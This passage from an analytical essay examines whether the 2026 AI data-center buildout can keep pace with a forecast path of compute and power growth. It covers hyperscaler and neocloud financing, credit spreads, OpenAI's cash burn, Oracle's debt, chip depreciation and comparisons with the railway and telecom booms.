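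Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their spending is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the whole buildout. But it leaves out the owners of the other 29%, which include most of the companies that would be most affected if lenders became more cautious.

### Power

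Estimates of the power used by AI data centers range from about 10 to 30 GW for roughly the same date, largely because they cover different things. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that the 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 GW. Epoch's power figures generally cover only the chips, and it estimates that a whole AI data center draws roughly twice as much because servers, networks and cooling also use power. At that ratio, the chips would need more than 20 GW of data-center capacity, while Dean's table gives 15 GW for the end of 2025. Juijn and colleagues' estimate for the start of 2026 is higher still, at 30 GW.

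By these figures, power is ahead of Dean's path even though the number of chips is slightly behind it. His table implies about 830 watts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch's chip estimate, doubled to cover the whole data center, implies more than 1,300. If the higher figure is more accurate, electricity will limit the buildout sooner than Dean's table suggests, because each addition to compute needs more power.

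The consultancy Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 95 in 2025, and 258 in 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Global data centre electricity consumption to reach 565TWh in 2026, says Gartner*. Those figures exclude cooling and other infrastructure, which Gartner does not divide between AI and conventional servers in the reported figures. If AI's share of that additional electricity is proportional to its share of server consumption, AI used an average of about 17 GW in 2025, and will use about 30 GW in 2026 and 45 GW in 2027.

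Dean's figures are for the end of each year, so I take the midpoints between them, which are about 22 GW for 2026 and 45 GW for 2027. Gartner's figure is well above Dean's for 2026 but level with it for 2027, because Gartner expects growth to slow from 1.8x to 1.5x while Dean expects power to more than double in 2027. Gartner's figures support the view that the buildout is on schedule now, but give less support to the steep rise that Dean's path requires in 2027.

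Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency is tracking 93 large "AI factories" by satellite, and that their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, or almost 3x a year. This overstates overall growth, because the sample consists of sites that companies are building or expanding. The agency expects the 93 sites to reach 50 GW when complete.

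Its more cautious forecast for all data centers is that the world will add 120 GW by the end of the decade, doubling today's total, with three quarters of the addition going to AI. That would be 90 GW of new AI capacity over about four years, while Dean's path adds 47 GW in 2026 and 2027 alone. Both can be right only if growth slows abruptly after 2027.

### The leading companies and their training runs

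OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the 3.4x a year that Dean assumed for the leading AI company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, and that because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Epoch thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster, from a smaller base.

The largest single sites have also grown faster than their earlier trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers 500 systems and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, needed 300 MW of power and cost about $7 billion in hardware. The paper estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact growth rate is less certain than the upward trend. According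 to the Epoch figures described earlier, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Training runs, by contrast, appear to be smaller than Dean expected. Dean expected the leading company to finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026 and one of 2 × 10^28 by March 2027. The highest outside estimates for a single run are about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 25 times the size of GPT-4's training run but an eighth of Dean's first figure and a fortieth of the second.

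Dean's path requires training compute to grow faster than it has historically. A run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's, four years after GPT-4 came out, requires growth of about 5.6x a year, while Pilz and colleagues put the historical rate at 4 to 5x. At the historical rate, the largest run in March 2027 would use between 5 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, and the industry would reach Dean's figure roughly four months to a year late. Training runs could therefore fall behind the scenario even if the historical trend continues.

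Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the buildout has kept to the assumed path, because AI companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs, and what they do publish can be hard to convert into FLOP. On its October call, for example, Microsoft said that MAI-Base-2, a model it had just finished pre-training, had 4 to 12 times greater "training compute efficiency" than other models it had tested. A ratio like this might reflect a better method, a smaller run or both.

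A company with enough chips for Dean's largest run might still choose a smaller one, so that it could use the chips for experiments or paying customers. OpenAI seems to have made this kind of choice with GPT-5.

Outsiders most need a breakdown of how each company uses its chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the compute that five leading developers devote to research, training and running models. Regular updates to these estimates could help test Dean's assumption that the leading company will devote a much larger share of its compute to experiments by the end of 2027. Capital spending figures can't test it, because a company may double its spending and use every new chip to serve customers.

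## Who pays for the buildout, and where does the money run out?

Companies pay for AI data centers from several sources, some of which would hold up in a financial panic and others of which could disappear within weeks. Roughly from most to least reliable, they are cash from operations, investment-grade bonds, project companies and leases, loans secured on chips, junk bonds, private credit and share sales. In the autumn of 2026, investors became much more cautious about the weaker borrowers but only slightly more cautious about the strongest.

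### Cash from operations

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have paid for most of their buildout from the profits of their existing businesses, but they now have little cash to spare. Their combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. It had been $151 billion one quarter earlier and $209 billion a year earlier. Another quarterly fall of the same size would make it negative by the end of the year. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, though a European Commission fine and the cost of inventory for its TPU sales explain part of that.

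These companies' earnings have not fallen. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four spent around $640 billion on long-lived assets over those twelve months, so their operations must have generated roughly $650 to $700 billion in cash, slightly less than they plan to spend in 2026. The range allows for finance leases, which require little cash upfront.

If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, they will need more money than their operations generate. If their cash from operations doesn't grow, the gap would be $300 to $350 billion. If it grows by a fifth, the gap would be about $200 billion, before any dividends or share buybacks. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts "We can fund this plan", which seems right for Amazon, but only with some borrowing.

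### Investment-grade bonds

Hyperscalers had sold $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by early December, more than 2.5 times their 2025 total, according to Reuters. Together, all AI-related borrowers had issued more than $500 billion of debt. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion in 2027, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. That would more than cover the gap, although some of it would replace older debt.

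The fund managers in KSL's September report worried about how much hyperscalers would borrow and how little warning the companies gave, though they did not expect defaults. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, and Loren Moran of Wellington Management said some were getting close to those limits. Alphabet had to offer buyers a large discount to complete its August sale, while the insurance broker Aon attracted $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds.

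The amounts are large even for the American bond market. US companies outside finance issued $940 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first ten months of 2026, according to Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026). Goldman's forecast for the hyperscalers alone equals 45% of that. The companies can probably raise the money, but bond buyers may find it harder to absorb another 60% increase in 2028.

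### Project companies and leases

A company can also get a data center without borrowing the full cost itself. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes how Meta did this with Hyperion, its site in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the project, and Meta owns the rest. A financing vehicle called Beignet raised about $27 billion of debt, around 90% of the project's value. Meta's rent will help repay the lenders.

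Meta's leases can run to 2049, but it can end them every four years. If it does, the site goes up for sale, and Meta must pay compensation if the price is below an agreed minimum. Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, cites an estimate that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments. An 11% fall in that cash would use up the margin. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, has a similar structure. Its main owners are funds run by BlackRock, and it has about $12.5 billion of bonds.

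These projects bring in new lenders, but the lenders still depend on Meta. When S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for the vehicles financing both sites. Moran noted that funds count such debt toward their exposure limit for the parent company. Project companies therefore add less to a hyperscaler's borrowing capacity than their size suggests.

Ordinary leases shift even more of the financing onto landlords. Alphabet has $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not yet started, on top of its purchase commitments. Landlords must raise the money to finish the leased buildings, so even a hyperscaler with plenty of cash can get its capacity late if a landlord's lenders pull out.

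### Loans on chips, junk bonds and private credit

Neoclouds have much less cash of their own. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 to $13.3 billion in 2026 and capital spending of $37 to $39 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Its debt is about $47 billion. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) reported net interest costs of $846 million, which is 23% of its revenue and four times its operating income. It expects interest costs of $1.05 to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

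CoreWeave borrows in two main ways, at very different rates. For a secured loan, it pledges the chips, and often the customer contracts that will pay for them, as collateral that lenders can claim if it defaults. Reuters reports that CoreWeave expects its next such loan to cost 7 to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. Its unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets, are rated below investment grade, or "junk", and yield around 17.5%.

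The 17.5% yield overstates what CoreWeave would pay to finance new chips. If it borrowed 90% of their cost at 7.25% and the rest at 17.5%, its average rate would be about 8.3%. CoreWeave doesn't intend to borrow even that last tenth at 17.5%, since its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customer prepayments and support from hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending. CoreWeave should receive about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months, which is roughly a quarter of a year's capital spending.

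CoreWeave's larger problem is that its debts last longer than its customers' contracts. Schmedders found that one of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average contract behind it. Its data-center leases run for 15 years or more, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reports from the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and Axios. If customers leave when their contracts end, CoreWeave will still owe rent and loan payments. Nvidia has promised to buy its unsold capacity until 2032, which reduces this risk as long as Nvidia stays financially strong. One analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) still calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

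Junk bond prices can change quickly in either direction. In June 2026, the data-center developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to build a site for CoreWeave in North Dakota. Six months earlier, investors had demanded 10% for the same project (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). So high yields in December 2026 do not show that the market will be closed in 2028. But a company that must raise money every few months can fail if the market closes even briefly.

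Private credit, which comes from funds that lend directly to companies, overlaps with the other kinds of debt. Funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, for instance, took part in a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave a couple of years ago. Such loans rarely trade, so outsiders have no daily price to watch and may learn late that lenders are pulling back.

Smaller neoclouds have raised much less of what they need. According to Parekh, Nebius has perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned 5 GW. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000.

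### Share sales, OpenAI and SoftBank

OpenAI depends on investors because it spends much more than it earns. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had projected, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). In a July presentation, it told investors that its negative free cash flow would total $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (period from Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*). The presentation also put its compute bill at $856 billion, up from the $600 billion it had given in February (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

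OpenAI has enough cash for now. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. If a third of its 2026 cash burn falls in the last quarter, about $45 billion would remain at the end of 2027, not counting any new share sales. If the July total still holds, OpenAI will need $193 billion more over the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. It would therefore need new money during 2028, unless its revenue grew faster than it expects.

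In Dean's forecast, the leading company avoids such a shortfall because it earns more than it spends on compute from 2026. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, about a quarter less than Dean projected. Its 2026 compute commitment of about $50 billion exceeds its expected revenue for that year. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. It lost about $567 million in the third quarter, according to Fakti.bg, while OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

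Raising money has also become harder. OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but had raised only about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion by November 10, according to Lee in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. The lower valuation is still enormous, so investors have hardly abandoned the company. But OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, and a listing is the most obvious way for it to raise money on the scale it needs.

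SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has spent $64.6 billion on a 13% stake in OpenAI, according to CNA's *SoftBank books US$7 billion quarterly loss on US data centre hit*. It borrowed part of the money. In March it arranged up to $40 billion in a bridge loan, which is a short-term loan used until other financing arrives. It drew $30 billion and decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion in September, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). Its financing costs still more than doubled in the July–September quarter, to 462 billion yen (about $3 billion).

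In the same quarter, SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion loss on power equipment for American data centers. According to Lee, chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto said the company had hurried to secure the equipment in advance and would now carry out "a thorough reassessment". About $2.85 billion of the loss was for non-refundable advance payments and the rest for contract changes and settlements, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026), which cites the company's filing.

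SoftBank's loss of over $3bn on gas turbine orders is weak evidence that the buildout is running out of money. SoftBank had reserved turbines with more than 13 GW of capacity, about 50% more than it needed, according to UA.News' *SoftBank loses over $3bn on gas turbine orders*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch. It therefore needed around 9 GW, close to the 9.2 GW of the gas plant that its subsidiary SB Energy announced in February, so it could give up a third of its reservations and still equip that plant. Lee also links the change of plan to the Democratic victory in the November midterm elections, but SoftBank took the loss in a quarter that ended in September, so its needs had probably changed before the vote.

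SB Energy's finances are more worrying than the turbines. Parekh reports that the company has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion of capital to fulfill them. It has not yet completed a data center, and its plan to sell shares to the public is on hold.

### The selloff of autumn 2026

Prices of AI companies' bonds and shares have fallen since October, as investors began to doubt that data centers would earn enough soon enough to justify the debt. Reuters measured how credit spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 changed over the three months to December 2. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

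| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) | Extra interest a year on $1B of new debt |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $1.5M |
| Major cloud companies | 18 | $1.8M |
| Chipmakers | 30 | $3.0M |
| Data-center projects | 118 | $11.8M |
| Oracle | 178 | $17.8M |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 | $55.7M |

These figures are only the changes in spreads. CoreWeave's yield of about 17.5% also includes the spread it already paid in September and the government bond yield. Borrowing costs rose by more than these figures if government bond yields rose over the same period. Gulf News reported in November that bond yields were reaching new highs.

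The increase in borrowing costs hardly matters for the strongest companies. An extra 15 basis points on the $420 billion that Goldman expects hyperscalers to borrow in 2027 would cost them $630 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $1 trillion that the four largest may spend. The amount of debt investors will accept is more likely to limit these companies than the interest rate is.

The tenant makes a large difference to spreads on data-center projects. They widened by 61 basis points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a site to Amazon, and by 290 for Galaxy's Helios site, whose tenant is CoreWeave. Delays matter too, as when S&P cut its rating on Edged Compute's bonds in late November after power transmission problems pushed the opening of its Chicago data center into 2028.

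New borrowing had slowed before these prices fell. Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt issuance dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few huge deals make up much of the total, so a single month can be misleading, but the drop suggests that some borrowers were already waiting or struggling to find lenders. The year's total of more than $500 billion is consistent with easy borrowing in the first half and much harder borrowing in the autumn.

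### Oracle

Oracle is a hyperscaler with some of a neocloud's weaknesses. It has a profitable software business, but it is building data centers, largely for OpenAI, faster than that business can pay for them. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion on data centers (Stan, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, 2026), and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion (World Journal, *AI燒錢有盡頭？*, 2026). At the end of August, it had $125 billion of borrowings and $36 billion in cash (CNA, *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*). S&P downgraded it in July, and its rating is now one step above junk. It could lose many of its lenders after another downgrade, because some bond funds are not allowed to buy junk bonds.

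On October 28, Oracle (2026) told investors that its capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, the two years from June 2026 to May 2028, and then fall. It promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, half by selling shares and half by borrowing. It expects positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028 and at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Oracle's shares rose 11% that day.

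The promise is less strict than it sounds. It excludes debt that Oracle refinances, and Oracle also expects suppliers to extend it credit (vendor financing) and customers to prepay or bring their own hardware. These arrangements reduce what Oracle has to raise from bond buyers, but the suppliers and customers have to find the money instead. Oracle includes vendor financing when it calculates its net debt.

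A large builder now plans to spend less from mid-2028. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding is also mid-2028, so on his forecast the builder's spending would start to fall just when AI companies had the most use for extra compute. Some of Oracle's sites may also open late. World Journal reports that in September Oracle gave formal notice that it might delay payments on a New Mexico site if obstacles kept the site from opening in 2028.

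### What a higher interest rate does to $1 billion of chips

Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays it in five equal yearly payments. At interest rate *r*, each payment is $1 billion × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−5). The neocloud makes these payments from the revenue left after running costs. CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the falling value of its equipment, was 62% of revenue in the third quarter. At that margin, the neocloud needs about $1.61 of revenue for every $1 it pays its lenders.

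| | At 7% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $244M | $298M |
| Total interest over five years | $219M | $492M |
| Yearly revenue needed | $393M | $481M |

Raising the rate from 7% to 15% more than doubles the interest but increases the revenue the neocloud needs by only 22%, because most of each payment covers the cost of the chips. At Dean's 2025 cost of $25,000 per H100-equivalent, it would have to charge a little over $1.10 an hour per H100-equivalent at 7% and nearly $1.40 at 15%, if customers rented all of them around the clock. With its revenue fixed by contract, it could afford about 18% fewer chips at the higher rate.

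The useful life of the chips matters about as much as the interest rate. If lenders wanted their money back in four years instead of five, the yearly payment at 7% would rise to $295 million, almost the same as the payment on a five-year loan at 15%. Contract length also matters, because if the customer left after three years, the neocloud would still owe $441 million on the 7% loan and would have to find new customers at the going price.

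Reports about those prices conflict. According to Gulf News, CoreWeave said that rents for its older chips rose 30 to 50% in the third quarter. The Information ran a headline in early December about unsold servers and falling rental rates. If rents fell by a quarter and running costs stayed the same, the neocloud borrowing at 7% would have about $146 million left each year to make a $244 million payment. A drop in rents can therefore do more damage than a doubling of the interest rate, and lenders who expect rents to fall may refuse to lend at any interest rate.

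### How much of the buildout could lenders stop?

Lenders could stop developers with unfinished sites and no strong tenant, and neoclouds that need new debt to complete their plans. They could probably slow Oracle but not stop it soon, because it has cash, contracts and other businesses. CoreWeave is somewhere in between, because it can still borrow against its chips, but most of its growth would stop if lenders refused such loans for a long time.

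There are no complete figures for these companies' share of planned compute, but two rough estimates are possible. The first uses power. Oracle plans to add 7 GW by May 2028, according to World Journal, and CoreWeave has contracts for about 2.9 GW beyond the 1.7 GW it has running. Together they would add about 10 GW. Over the 19 months to May 2028, the world would add about 36 GW of AI capacity at the average pace the International Energy Agency expects, or nearly 60 GW if growth followed Dean's path. The two companies' share would be between a sixth and just over a quarter. CoreWeave may need longer to use all its contracts, which would lower the share, but including smaller neoclouds would raise it.

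The second estimate uses debt. Borrowers other than hyperscalers issued more than $220 billion of AI debt in 2026, almost a quarter of the $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine large companies to spend on capital assets that year. Part of this money paid for sites that hyperscalers will rent, and some went to chipmakers.

Both estimates suggest that about a fifth of planned compute, and perhaps a quarter, depends on lenders who could realistically withdraw. If the world's stock of compute would otherwise have grown 2.25x in a year, losing a fifth to a quarter of the new chips would cut that to between 1.9x and 2x. The loss might be smaller, since hyperscalers could buy some of the chips and take over some of the sites. Microsoft provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Schmedders, and has been waiting for outside suppliers to deliver capacity.

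If no company could borrow in the bond market, the four largest hyperscalers could still spend the $650 to $700 billion that their operations bring in, which is close to their 2026 spending. They might choose to spend less, because their shareholders also want returns, but lenders could not force them to stop. In the calculation for 2028 above, flat worldwide spending still increased the stock of compute by 1.8x.

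A credit squeeze would slow OpenAI's buildout much more than the world's. OpenAI loses money, and it relies on Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy, which all need outside financing. Alphabet designs its own chips, owns many of its data centers and can fund most of its spending from its other businesses. The fast-takeoff scenarios depend on one company holding a growing share of the world's compute. That company doesn't have to be OpenAI, and a squeeze that held OpenAI back could increase Alphabet's share.

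## Is it a bubble, and what would a crash do to the supply of compute?

In a bubble, investors pay so much for assets, or build so many of them, that the income from those assets never justifies the cost. This can happen even when the technology works, so AI could be as useful as its developers hope and still lose its investors a great deal of money. Railway investments ruined many British shareholders in the 1840s, but trains still ran on the lines. The internet kept growing after the companies that laid much of its fiber went bankrupt.

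Falling share prices reduce the supply of compute only if companies then buy fewer chips. Between June and mid-November 2026, the companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock-market value, according to Schmedders, but the chips they had already delivered were still running.

Schmedders also cites the consultancy Gartner, which projects a gap of $4.9 trillion through 2030 between AI revenue and what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. If Gartner is right, AI investment is in a bubble, but nobody can forecast AI revenue four years ahead with much confidence, because small differences in annual growth compound. For example, revenue that grew 60% a year instead of 40% would be 1.7 times as large after four years.

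### Suppliers that fund their customers

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer agrees to spend $10 billion on the company's cloud services. The cloud company records its investment as an asset and the developer's payments as revenue, even though it may have supplied all the money for those payments itself.

In its October 2026 stability report, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 publicly disclosed circular deals made since 2023. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, the deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future purchases. Hyperscalers led the equity investments, mostly in financially weaker AI companies.

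The equity equals only about a fifth of the purchases the AI companies have promised, so they can't pay for them just by handing the investors' money back, and must get the rest from customers, lenders or new shareholders. The deals are therefore less circular than the name suggests, but they depend heavily on the AI companies' growth.

The IMF's main worry is that investors could suffer several losses at once. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus built for OpenAI, a major customer for its chips (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia would become liable for the lease and would probably lose chip sales to OpenAI at the same time.

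Outsiders can't easily tell how much demand would remain without such support. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned in June that companies disclose little about these deals and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Companies could also build too much without misleading anyone. A BIS paper, *The AI investment race*, models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. Each has reason to spend early and heavily because a late starter may win nothing. In the model, companies together commit more than the market can support, and larger booms are followed by deeper busts. This seems a fair description of AI companies' incentives, but the model can't show how much of their current spending is excessive.

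### How long does an AI chip last?

When a company buys equipment, its accountants spread the cost over the years the company expects to use it, and each year's share is called depreciation. Chips that cost $1 billion reduce profit by $167 million a year over six years, or $250 million a year over four. The company pays for the chips on the same date either way, so assuming a longer life raises the profit it reports in the early years without making it richer.

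Large technology companies mostly assume that their AI hardware has a useful life of five or six years. In an analysis reported by Fortune (2026) in April, the investor Chris Brightman argues that the real figure is much lower, because chips soon stop earning enough to cover their purchase price, running costs and financing. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) reports an estimate that assuming four years instead would add roughly $200 billion to the companies' depreciation over three years.

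Amazon and Meta changed their assumptions about server life in opposite directions in January 2025. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta raised the expected life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The changes left the two companies only half a year apart on the servers concerned, although critics treat the opposite moves as evidence that the estimates are arbitrary.

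The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) tests a much larger change. It calculates that ten hyperscalers' accounts imply an average life of about seven years for their property and equipment, and that cutting this to three years would lower their combined operating profit margin by more than nine percentage points. A rough calculation gives a slightly smaller fall. The companies' fixed assets equal 46% of their revenue, so yearly depreciation would rise by 8.7 percentage points, from about 6.6% of revenue to 15.3%. The scenario is harsh because it gives buildings as well as chips a three-year life.

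Rental prices are the best evidence for longer chip lives. Goldman Sachs found that rents for the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, had stayed high enough to imply lives of five to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Companies can train new models on the latest chips for a year or two, then use the same chips to serve customers. But Goldman was looking at rents during a shortage, and old chips might not keep their value if a crash reduced demand.

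This dispute affects lenders more directly than the supply of compute. If chips earn money for only four years, a five-year loan secured on them is risky. Lenders who believe this will lend less or want their money back sooner, even if every existing chip still works.

### What fund managers expect

Bank of America surveyed fund managers between November 6 and 12, 2026, and 169 of them answered its global questions. More of them named an AI bubble than any other risk (34%, up from 23% in October), according to Kommersant's *Долги растут не по уму*. Another 31% named a credit crisis at a hyperscaler, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported (*לראשונה זה 20 שנה*). The share expecting at least one big technology company to cut its capital spending within six months rose from 30% to 52%.

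The managers had also made their largest monthly cut to technology holdings since June 2006, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. But only 3% expected a recession, so most seem to have expected less AI spending rather than a general crash.

Fear of a bubble has not predicted lower spending so far. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports that 45% had named an AI bubble as the biggest risk in the same survey a year earlier. The four largest hyperscalers then increased their quarterly spending by 84%. Views on how companies should use their cash have changed more. In November 2025, 29% wanted more capital spending. A year later only 16% did, and 42% preferred companies to strengthen their balance sheets.

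The expected cut may also matter less than it sounds. One company could announce a cut while the others spent more, and Microsoft's two reductions to its 2026 forecast did not mean it wanted less compute.

### Evidence of demand

Cloud revenue grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, rising 39% at Amazon's AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, according to TelecomTV. Google's figure overstates the growth in services because it includes sales of its TPU systems to other data-center operators. The research firm Synergy found that growth in the whole cloud market had accelerated for 12 straight quarters, reaching 55%.

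These percentages imply that the three businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or nearly $160 billion annualized. Their parent companies plan to spend almost $600 billion on capital assets in 2026, which the extra revenue would take almost four years to match, even before running costs. This overstates the payback time, because much of the spending is on unfinished sites or other businesses. But the argument about chip lifetimes still matters, because the investment could pay off comfortably if the chips are used for six years and would probably lose money if they are used for only three.

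Some of the revenue also comes from AI developers that the cloud companies have funded, so fast growth shows that customers are using the capacity, but not that they could pay for it without their investors.

Shortages are further evidence against a glut. Microsoft has been waiting for capacity, and CoreWeave said that rents for its older chips were rising. In a glut, equipment stands idle and rents fall, and so far there are only scattered reports of that. The most important suppliers have also sold most of their production years in advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*, but this is weaker evidence because buyers who fear a shortage tend to order too much, as SoftBank did with its gas turbines.

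Some large banks remain optimistic. Morgan Stanley expects the AI investment boom to make 2027 a good year for taking risks, and Goldman Sachs expects American shares to rise 17% in 12 months, according to Globes. Both banks earn fees from selling companies' shares and bonds, so they have a financial interest in optimism. In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in January that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, but noted that share prices had risen far above what bond prices implied.

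The evidence for a bubble so far is stronger for particular companies than for compute as a whole. A neocloud can go bankrupt because it borrowed too much at high rates, even if customers want every chip it owns. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newer cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

### Railways and fiber

Two earlier booms suggest what a crash might look like. British railway investment peaked in 1847 at close to 7% of GDP, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), a history of the Railway Mania. By the early 1850s, investment had fallen by roughly three quarters. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and the next big railway boom came only in the mid-1860s. Companies abandoned about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorized, but Britain's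 network still grew from around 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850.

The telecom boom of 1996 to 2002 was smaller relative to the economy. American carriers' capital spending peaked in 2000 at nearly $120 billion, about 1.2% of GDP, and had halved by 2003, according to the trade association USTelecom. In 2022 it was still below its 2000 peak, even before adjusting for inflation. Carriers had laid far more fiber than they could use, and most of it was still unused in 2002. New owners bought networks very cheaply. In 2003, for instance, a Singaporean company paid $250 million for more than 60% of Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea cables.

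| | British railways | US telecom | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak investment | about 7% of GDP (1847) | about 1.2% of GDP (2000) | over 2% of US GDP planned for 2026 |
| Fall in investment | about three quarters in five years | about half in three years | none so far |
| Recovery | new boom after almost 20 years | over 20 years | – |
| Life of the main asset | decades | decades | about four to six years |

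The AI figure compares the four largest hyperscalers' planned spending with US GDP. It is a rough guide, because it includes some spending that is abroad or unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies. Narrower measures give lower figures. In October 2025, Carrier Management (2025) reported an IMF estimate that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the dot-com boom, from 1995 to 2000. That estimate is now out of date. By June 2026, computing infrastructure's share of GDP had roughly doubled to about 1.5%, implying a rise of about 0.75 percentage points, according to Epoch AI figures in Shaping Tomorrow.

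By these measures, the AI boom is larger than the telecom boom but much smaller than the Railway Mania. The speed of the rise also matters. IMF (2026) data from January showed that total IT investment had reached a similar share of GDP to the dot-com years, but had risen more gradually. The hyperscalers have accelerated their spending since then.

Recovery took much longer in both earlier cases than an AI chip is likely to last. A chip that sits in a warehouse for ten years is nearly worthless, but railways and fiber could still be used once demand caught up. A company could leave a fiber unused for ten years, then connect newer equipment at each end and send far more data through it than its builders had planned.

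### What happens to the chips in a crash

If a company goes bankrupt, its lenders may seize its chips or sell the company, and the new owner will usually keep the chips running if the rent exceeds the running costs. This condition is much easier to meet than Brightman's test, because the new owner doesn't have to recover the original purchase price.

The neocloud in the earlier example needed about $1.12 an hour for each H100-equivalent, with about 43 cents covering running costs and the rest repaying a five-year loan at 7%. Suppose the neocloud fails, and another company buys its chips for 30% of their original price, with a three-year loan at the same rate. The new owner needs only about 75 cents an hour, so it can charge a third less and still repay its lenders. Even if rents fell to 50 cents, it would lose less by running the chips than by switching them off.

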